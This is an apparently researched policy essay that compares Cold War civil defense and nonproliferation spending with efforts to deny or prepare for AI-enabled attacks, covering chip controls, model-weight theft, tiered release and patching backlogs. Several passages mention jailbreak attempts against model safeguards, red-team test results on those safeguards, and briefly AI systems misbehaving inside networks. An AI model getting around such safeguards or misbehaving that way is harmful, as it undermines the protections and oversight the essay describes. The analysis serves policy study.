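| Energy Department nonproliferation | 2026 | 2.4 |

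How much more nonproliferation cost than civil defense depends heavily on which programs are counted. On a broad count, a year of preventing the spread and theft of weapons cost about nine times as much as an average year of civil defense. On a narrow count, it cost less than twice as much. The broad count better fits the meaning of nonproliferation used here because it includes dismantling weapons and guarding material, which are forms of denial.

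Agencies also move programs between categories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that $234 million of an apparent increase in nonproliferation funding for fiscal 2016 came from the Energy Department starting to count its counterterrorism and incident response program, whose specialists would help after an explosion. Without the counterterrorism and counterproliferation line, the 2026 figure would fall from $2.4 billion to $1.9 billion.

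Inflation adjustments add a smaller error. The 1977-dollar figures for 1951 appropriations are about 3.1 times the original amounts, although consumer prices rose by a factor of only 2.3 between those years. Adjusting every year's spending by consumer prices would lower the thirty-year total for civil defense by about a tenth.

The missing costs are a bigger problem. The civil defense total leaves out what states, cities and households spent. The 2008 figure for attack preparation leaves out general disaster programs, and the nonproliferation figures leave out most intelligence work and the American forces that protected allies such as South Korea and West Germany. Even a small share of the cost of those forces, if counted as nonproliferation, would far exceed everything else in the table. Schwartz has written that nobody in the federal government has a clear idea of what it spends on nuclear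 weapons and related programs.

The figures also come from different decades, so they aren't evidence that officials weighed shelters against better locks in the same budget. They do show that federal civil defense spending was small by almost any standard. NTI puts American spending on defenses against nuclear attack through 1996 at $937 billion, including air defense, missile defense and antisubmarine warfare. Civil defense spending through 1980 was little more than 1 percent of that.

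Nonproliferation budgets have also declined. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2017 Budget* (2016) criticized President Obama for requesting $1.8 billion, $760 million less than the core programs had received five years earlier, adjusted for inflation. But the treaty and the inspections did not depend on that money the way a shelter program depends on its annual appropriation.

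### From civil defense to emergency management

Congress passed separate laws for natural disasters and enemy attack in 1950, but officials soon combined the work. The housing agency ran disaster relief until 1953, when the civil defense agency took over (Hogue and Bea 2006, *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*). By 1955, according to Roberts, 39 states allowed their civil defense programs to deal with natural disasters.

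In the early 1970s local disaster preparedness became the main purpose of much of the program. John Davis, who ran civil defense under Nixon, called this "a major shift in emphasis" in his report for fiscal 1971. The following year the government adopted a "dual-use" policy, under which the same plans and procedures would serve for both attacks and peacetime disasters. Blanchard complains that many local directors then lost interest in preparing for nuclear attack, and that the federal agency did little to make them do so.

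The White House budget office tried to reverse the policy in late 1975. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had recommended $124 million for fiscal 1977, but the budget office thought the program had drifted into peacetime disasters, which it considered a state and local responsibility. The administration asked Congress for $76 million and limited federal aid to preparing for attack. Congress provided $87 million. Blanchard calls the increase unprecedented, after a quarter century in which Congress had usually cut the request.

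State and local officials wanted one federal agency for every kind of emergency, partly because of the dispute over dual use. Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging five agencies. In 1981 Congress explicitly allowed civil defense money to go toward peacetime disasters, as long as this did not weaken preparations for an attack. Congress removed that condition in 1994 when it repealed the Civil Defense Act and moved the remaining powers into the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which treats an attack as one hazard among many.

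Civil defense continued mostly as warning systems, emergency communications, command centers and evacuation plans, while the public shelters and their supplies did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Agency Funding for Homeland Security and Other Activities* reports that disaster relief made up 75 to 90 percent of FEMA's budget in most years before fiscal 2002, so the agency's budget does not show how much civil defense survived.

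Roberts describes how this happened in Portland, Oregon. A storm in October 1962 killed 40 people, and officials found the civil defense agency's warnings and communications inadequate. The city council abolished the program the next year, along with 11 full-time jobs. The police and fire departments then took over its underground command center and its evacuation planning.

### The historians' dispute

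In the two official histories, Yoshpe and Blanchard blame presidents and Congress. Blanchard argues that the obstacles were social and political rather than technical, since every government study he examined found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives. He attributes much of the public argument to "massive ignorance." This explanation is too simple, because many critics were asking what survivors would do after the first month, which the studies barely covered.

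The historian Dee Garrison gives the critics a much larger role. *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006) argues that civil defense failed because Americans came to doubt that it could protect them, and that protesters helped spread this doubt. In 1955 New York police arrested more than two dozen people who refused to take shelter during a national air-raid drill. By 1960 hundreds were refusing, including mothers who had brought their children, and the government held the last annual drill in 1961.

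Protest is a good explanation for the end of the drills and for part of the resistance to crisis relocation in the 1980s. It does not explain the first and deepest budget cuts, which Congress made before the 1955 arrests. According to Blanchard, testimony from peace and religious groups even helped the shelter bill in 1963, because skeptical congressmen found it so poor that they began to side with the civil defense officials. He also suggests that Johnson and McNamara may have tired of giving these groups a platform. If so, protest contributed slightly to the bill's failure in 1964.

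Roberts objects to judging civil defense only by how well it would have worked in a nuclear war. He accepts that shelters and evacuation would have been of limited use, but argues that the program brought ordinary people into public service and left states and cities free to adapt it to their own dangers. He thinks today's homeland security programs, with their detailed federal instructions, do both less well.

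His largest numbers come from the Second World War, when between 5 and 11 million Americans volunteered for civil defense work. These numbers are weak evidence about the Cold War program, and they don't measure lives saved. His account of Hurricane Betsy in 1965 is more relevant. Civil defense officials in and around New Orleans ran shelters for tens of thousands of people, but the storm killed at least 75. Edward Teller, a nuclear weapons physicist who strongly supported civil defense, said that a faster evacuation would have saved lives. The city's civil defense director answered that residents had received adequate warning. They disagreed about how well civil defense had responded to the flood, but by then both assumed that responding to floods was its job.

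## Denying access to dangerous AI: what could play the part of fissile material

Nothing in AI is as hard to make, as easy to detect and as hard to copy as highly enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, because only a few factories make them and training a leading model can take 10,000 chips or more. But a finished model runs on only a few chips, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy them. Denying access can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, probably by months or a few years, but is unlikely to prevent it indefinitely.

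### The case for AI nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating AI like nuclear material. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to let small groups carry out attacks that once required a government, such as engineering a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. They argue that rival governments may deter one another by threatening sabotage, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to keep terrorists from getting the means of attack.

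The proposal would block three routes to a dangerous model: training one, stealing one, and misusing one that a company hosts. Governments would block the first by tracking advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license naming each buyer, and buyers would report whenever they resold or moved chips. Officers would visit data centers to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. A chip could also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several known points, and it would shut down if it left its permitted country.

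Protecting weights from theft means vetting employees, limiting who can reach the files and sharing intelligence about hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists, as well as employees who believe in releasing models to everyone. They think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible, partly because the effort would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

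Developers of hosted models would filter inputs and outputs, check the identity of scientists who need help with sensitive work, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model helped someone cause mass harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

The three expect rivals to cooperate on this for the same reason the United States paid to secure Russian uranium. China, like the United States, does not want terrorists to have an AI virologist.

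### Testing the possible chokepoints

| | Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Model weights | Hosted access | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few plants can make them | Few factories, many owners | Scarce only while secret | Few companies host the best models | Few people can advance the frontier |
| Detection | Radiation, weight | Large data centers are visible, single chips are not | No reliable method | The host can log every request | Interviews, job changes |
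| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without a factory | Quick and nearly free | Others can train on the answers | Knowledge spreads in papers and conversation |
| Civilian use | Small | Very large | Very large | Very large | Very large |

Among the possible counterparts to fissile material, chips are the scarcest. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

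However, an attacker may not need many chips. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Every additional nuclear bomb uses up more uranium or plutonium, whereas a trained model can run wherever someone has a copy and suitable hardware.

Model weights are the worst candidate for AI's equivalent of fissile material once they leave the developer's control. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a developer that deletes a model cannot prove that no copies remain.

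In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. A model can also be copied without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used this method on its models. Better security for the weights would not stop distillation, because hosting companies sell the models' answers to customers.

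A developer that hosts its model has more control over it than an exporter has over uranium it has already sold. The developer can refuse requests, investigate suspicious patterns of use or close accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. These protections don't stop someone who can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

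Few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But an attacker using a finished model doesn't need these researchers. And if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching human researchers will reveal less about who is building new models.

Civilian demand for all four candidates is so large that restricting any of them would burden many legitimate users. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that no clear line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast with nuclear technology when they call reprocessing unique to bomb-making, because Japan and other countries have separated plutonium for reactor fuel. Their main point still holds, because most power reactors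 never need weapons-grade uranium, while ordinary businesses need the same chips and models that an attacker would.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the best models can do at the time, and reaching it requires ever larger clusters of chips. A fixed capability is a particular skill, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. It may be extremely expensive to achieve at first, but later developers can reproduce it for much less. Preventing misuse means controlling fixed capabilities, because a model that can help people hack is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

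She asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon required less and less uranium, and less enrichment. At first inspectors could watch enrichment plants and large stocks. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a weapon, and anyone with a big plot of land would come under suspicion. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

The speed of the fall determines how long denial can work. If the cost of a capability falls by the same factor every year, then:

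years = log(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold a year. If cost falls at the same rate, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $10 million in a year and $1 million in two. His 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and other estimates go slightly higher:

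| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 6.6 |
| 3 times | Low end of the estimates Barnett cites | 4.2 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's range | 1.2 |
| 60 times | MIRI estimate | 1.1 |

The last row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least computation. Its average depends on subjective weights, and Ho calls the evidence in this field "pretty shoddy."

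Computation is also only part of the cost. Cheaper chips would shorten these times, while counting salaries, data and failed experiments would lengthen them. Some improvements may also help large developers more than small ones. In one experiment Ho describes, a newer model design cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs about 30 times larger. If that pattern holds generally, the last part of the fall to $1 million could take longer than the first.

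Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year.

Meanwhile, leading models are becoming more expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars per model and projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. A developer with a small budget can therefore fall further behind the leaders and still reach a capability that was dangerous when the leaders first had it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model.

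Hendrycks and colleagues justify their focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its test performance. This is good evidence that more chips make better models, but it doesn't show that a particular skill will keep requiring as many chips as it does now.

### How far open models lag behind

An attacker doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap if someone else publishes a model's weights. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

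Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

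These figures may understate the time between a capability's first appearance and its open release, because leading companies have more capable systems they have not released. Even so, the delay is much shorter than the two years in the calculation. It also depends on the few companies that can afford to train such models and choose to release them openly. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to influence those companies, and some of the most important are in China.

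On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure.

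The draft would do little about models that are already public, since it exempts technology released as open source, and it provides for simpler licensing of other open-source exports. But AsiaOne cites a July report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If those companies stopped publishing their best weights, the open-weight lag would probably grow. Chinese officials would be restricting access at least partly to protect a commercial and military advantage, much as the nuclear powers limited the spread of the bomb partly to preserve their own.

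### Chip controls and smuggling

American controls on selling advanced chips to China come closest to a working system for denying access to AI. Their main target is a rival state, so we can learn little from them about stopping terrorists. AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep American companies in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

Recent criminal cases show how smugglers move the chips. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of a California businessman whom it accuses of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a smuggling case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors called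 a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure." EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes alleged smuggling through seemingly legitimate companies, with relabeled goods and stops in Southeast Asia. A. Q. Khan's network similarly moved centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai.

At the usual eight chips per server, the 130 servers would hold 1,040 chips, about a tenth of the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the rest of the server, $300 million would buy 6,000 chips. Smuggling on this scale helps a large developer but may not by itself supply enough chips to train a leading model. But a terrorist group could run an open model on one of those servers or rent the computing power legally.

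The rules also have gaps that companies can exploit without smuggling. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reports new American guidance to stop Chinese companies from acquiring advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries, though data centers that already have them can keep operating. Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have reportedly found weaknesses in Nvidia's own checks.

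### Objections to the nuclear framework

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison because AI has uses in nearly every industry, needs no input that a few countries can withhold for long, and grows in strategic value gradually. A first atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while a slightly better model usually brings a slight advantage. The commentary describes nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. It predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make advanced chips and that controls will give them more reason to try.

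The point about gradual value is less convincing for misuse, because even a modest improvement could matter a great deal if it let people without scientific training produce a pathogen for the first time. The commentary also says that more physics PhDs would make weapons easier to acquire, yet governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. However, an AI model, unlike a physicist, can be copied onto thousands of computers overnight.

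Its argument about withholding inputs is much stronger, and supporters of denial have three main replies. One is that delay has value even if the capability eventually spreads. Toner agrees, and favors limited efforts to postpone wide access, provided society uses the time to prepare. AI Frontiers also concedes that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. Their disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore about whether denial can be the main protection for many years.

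Another reply is that frontier training is still concentrated. Klyman and Piliero, otherwise skeptical of the nuclear comparison, accept that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips. Toner likewise finds export controls far more realistic for limiting the number of world-class clusters than for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. This supports controls on the companies and states that train frontier models. Such controls help against terrorists only if those companies and states also keep dangerous weights private.

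Supporters can also point out that nuclear controls helped even though they leaked. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb, but the controls delayed other buyers and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that their controls on chips need not be perfect to be useful. The comparison is fair for chips, since each smuggled shipment adds only limited computing power. A leak of a model's weights is much worse, because the thief has the finished product, whereas Khan's stolen centrifuge designs gave Pakistan only the start of a long industrial project.

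### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. Such an agency could count chips, inspect large data centers and check the training runs there, but it could not search the world for model weights.

Barnett describes a scheme in which governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation and move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to those centers. Monitoring devices would ideally distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing a company's secrets. If governments didn't trust the devices, they could, as a last resort, switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm they were off.

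Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because they don't stick to pipes or disappear into waste. But if the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1 percent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a run at the top of Barnett's range. A government might also refuse inspections of its military data centers, even if it had nothing to hide.

Inspectors would also have to act before a banned training run finished. The IAEA can find diverted uranium months later and still ask a country to return it, but once a dangerous model exists, an agency would need to monitor every cluster that could run it, including very small ones.

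The limit on training would have to fall as methods improved. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At Ho's tenfold rate, training it in the same time would take 1,000 chips in one year, 100 in two and 10 in three, about as many as one or two servers hold. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict research that makes training more efficient, and to interview researchers to check that they comply. This would postpone Toner's problem but would require controls on scientific work that go well beyond anything in the Nonproliferation Treaty.

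His plan is meant to let governments restrain AI development as a whole, partly because of the risk of human extinction. He says it is less useful to governments that would accept much weaker assurance. Someone worried only about hackers and terrorists might reasonably find it too burdensome.

The existing IAEA is poorly placed to control access to dangerous AI. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that it cannot update its guidance as fast as AI changes and has no mandate to monitor models that terrorists might use. They also think nuclear-style verification fails once people can run capable models on their own hardware. They propose taxing AI developers and users according to how much each product could contribute to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Developers could reduce the tax by adding safeguards, restricting access to dangerous models or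 funding nonproliferation work.

Pan and Cheng find a legal basis in Resolution 1540, which already requires every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and they want governments to affirm that this duty covers AI. The tax would give a company a reason to reconsider before publishing dangerous weights, but officials would first have to agree on how much risk each model adds, which Pan and Cheng admit may be impossible to measure precisely.

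## Civil defense against AI-enabled attacks

If restrictions can only delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, the people it threatens have to use the delay to prepare. Supporters usually call this approach resilience. It has an advantage over fallout shelters, because the models that help attackers can also find and repair the weaknesses attackers would exploit. But in 2026 AI found software flaws much faster than people fixed them. Most of the remaining work falls on hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers who have little money for it.

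### The case for resilience

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, Toner would use this time to help operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, build the newest models' capabilities into ordinary security software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, she suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She calls these lists a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

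Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it everywhere at once, and a society that had relied on it would have no other defense ready. They also expect the controls to grow. A government trying to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The US government has already ordered one such restriction, an export control directive to suspend all access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) links to its statement on the directive. By August, Anthropic was widening access again.

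One precedent is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. The industry responded by rewarding people who reported flaws, automating tests and making repairs faster, without restricting who could own a computer. For years, free automated tools have found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. This is reassuring about finding flaws but less so about exploiting them, because those tools mostly reported that a program had crashed and it took an expert to turn the crash into an attack, whereas some AI models can now both find flaws and exploit them.

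Bernardi and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the harm. If terrorists want to hack a power grid, for example, avoidance includes international agreements to prosecute them, defense includes using AI to find and fix the grid's flaws before the terrorists do, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. In the formula for expected harm, avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defense reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage.

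The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses the term "civil defense," but mainly for protection against accidents. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents," in which AI systems misbehave inside networks too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. Jackson advises people to keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach, and utilities to keep the ability to run without AI. Manual controls would also help after a deliberate attack. Jackson also gives governments a competitive reason to pay for resilience. In a simple projection, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5 percent lower costs from accidents and misuse eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

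### Shelters, interceptors and response plans

| Nuclear measure | Against a cyberattack | Against a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Repaired software; networks divided so that a break-in cannot spread | Cleaner indoor air; respirators |
| Interceptor | Software that spots an intruder and cuts off access | Early detection, then drugs before people fall ill |
| Response plan | Clean backups; manual operation; practice in restarting systems | Spare hospital capacity; rapid vaccine production |

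A shelter protects its occupants equally well whether or not their neighbors have one. The protection an organization gets from repairing its software depends partly on the security of other organizations. A hospital with excellent security can still lose its patient records if a hacker breaks into its billing company.

### Tiered release and Project Glasswing

Tiered release is a limited form of denial. A developer gives its most capable model to vetted defenders first, then to others gradually or with some abilities blocked. The largest example began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

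Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through a program called Project Glasswing. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

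Since then the company has tried to spread the model's benefits faster than it expands access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. A customer receives a suggested repair or a warning but cannot ask the model to write an attack. The company also sells a general version, Claude Fable, that blocks most security work.

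In October it merged its programs for security professionals into three tiers. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports how often the safeguards stopped a simulated attack:

| Access | Who qualifies | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Blocked at the first request every time |
| Defense | Hospitals, utilities, small security firms, proven researchers | Blocked in 46 of 50 trials |
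| Red Team | Organizations that test defenses by attacking them with permission | Never blocked; attack completed in 34 of 50 trials |
| Specialized | Verified testers of systems such as power grids, reviewed with the US government | Not given |

Protection against misuse by Red Team users depends on vetting and monitoring, and monitoring generally requires them to let Anthropic retain their data. A dishonest employee of an approved company poses the same kind of threat as the insiders who stole Russian uranium.

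People outside the program also depend on those inside it to share what they learn. Quartz (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey objected to contracts that could stop members from warning others about urgent risks. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he complained that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release in detail.

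### More flaws than people can fix

Much of the world's software relies on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models have found in them. The figures for November 2, 2026, nearly seven months after the announcement, were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
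| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of the company's reports. If all 629 patches came after the April announcement, maintainers completed about 90 a month, and at that pace the other 4,458 reports would take another four years. The work could take less time, since many reports are recent and some flaws turn out to be duplicates or not worth fixing. But the count doesn't show whether users have installed the patches, which offer no protection until then.

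The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies that own their code move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Business customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on sale.

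*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher account. It found only 217 fixes in the company's public ledger when the dashboard showed 629. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even by the dashboard's count, fixes have lagged behind discoveries.

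Attackers have so far used few of the software flaws found by AI. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 2 of the 442 flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. Todd cites attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found by any AI, which is about the usual rate for software flaws. An attacker needs a flaw in a system that is both reachable and worth attacking, and most flaws don't qualify. However, these counts cover only flaws that defenders found, so they can miss flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

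A wave of critical flaws that became public in October 2026 became known as "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency security teams were strained and takes this as a sign of the system working. That is plausible, but strained teams have little capacity left for a second wave.

### How much delay a defense needs

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how long the defense takes to put in place:

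shortfall = months to field the defense − months of buffer − months of advance warning

For hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a recent estimate of the buffer. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The times to field each defense below are assumptions, and the table leaves out advance warning:

| Defense | Months to field | Shortfall with a 7-month buffer | Shortfall with a 12-month buffer |
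|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker repairs its code and updates users automatically | 2 | None | None |
| A hospital replaces or isolates its old equipment | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| A government builds a stockpile of respirators | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| Owners improve ventilation in most large buildings | 120 | 113 | 108 |

The hospital needs 11 more months. If tests gave six months' warning of the capability and the hospital started then, the shortfall would drop to five months. Developers might cover that by holding back open releases a little longer, or the hospital might disconnect its most exposed machines first. Toner favors this kind of delay in releases and also wants better forecasts of dangerous skills.

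The ventilation work would take longer than any realistic delay. Governments that want slow-to-build defenses have to start them before anyone knows which capability will make them necessary, as Switzerland did with its shelters.

### The same model on both sides

Uranium was of little use for protecting a city. The Spartan interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads, but uranium could not strengthen basements or treat burns. By contrast, an AI model that can find a vulnerability in a program can also show the program's owner what to fix. Software companies can read their own source code, which attackers often cannot, and tiered release can give them early access to the model so that they can search for vulnerabilities first.

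Fixing software flaws can also be cheap. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated security systems. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

The cost-exchange ratio depends mostly on how the fix is installed. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on AI to find a new flaw, and the software's maker spends $1,000 to find the same flaw and $9,000 to check and fix it. If the program updates itself, the defense costs $10,000 and the ratio is 10. If 10,000 organizations each spend $50 of staff time installing the update, the cost rises to $510,000 and the ratio to 510.

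These invented figures count only one attacker, which makes defense look hopeless. An interceptor can stop only the warheads within its reach, but a repair makes a flaw useless to everyone who has found it. If 100 groups had each spent $1,000 to find the same flaw, the repair would make $100,000 of their spending worthless. The ratio would then be 0.1 with automatic updates and 5.1 without them. Criminals also need a profit, so defenders can stop them by making attacks cost more than the ransom brings in. A hostile government may not care about profit, and it can keep looking for flaws that nobody else has found.

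Defense is therefore probably easier for a browser or a phone than for the control system of a water plant, where someone may have to schedule a shutdown for each update, even if AI writes it. Toner accepts that the newest models can sometimes protect against older ones, but she treats this as only one part of adaptation.

### Biological attacks

The evidence on how much AI helps with biology is mixed. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for that skill had already begun. Given how closely open-weight models trail the frontier in 2026, that buffer has probably ended.

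OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 percent of difficult questions about laboratory problems in the Virology Capabilities Test, published that April, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of practical skill in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial suggests that hands-on skill was still an obstacle in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that this remains true, because much stronger models have come out since.

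Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument on such obstacles. An attacker has to obtain materials and equipment and know how to use them, and governments can make each step harder without controlling AI, for example by screening DNA orders. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. Strictly speaking, DNA screening is also a form of denial, because it restricts access to materials.

The cost of a defense depends heavily on whether it works against one pathogen or many. The federal preparedness agency's estimate of $7 billion over five years for four threats comes to $350 million a year for each. If a skilled group could switch to a fifth pathogen for $3.5 million, covering it for one year at that rate would cost the government 100 times as much.

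Respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, assuming $30 each, and that cost would not rise if an attacker switched to another airborne pathogen. Respirators easily pass Nitze's test of cost at the margin, while vaccines against single pathogens fail it. But respirators don't protect against every kind of attack, so drugs and vaccines are still worth having for the worst pathogens.

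### The civil defense record as a test

American civil defense faltered because everyone shared responsibility for it and no one was required to fund it. Cybersecurity has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced security tools. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after 2001 that a company may not invest in protection if an attack can still reach it through a careless neighbor. Volunteers who maintain free software have even less reason to spend time on fixes that mostly benefit large companies.

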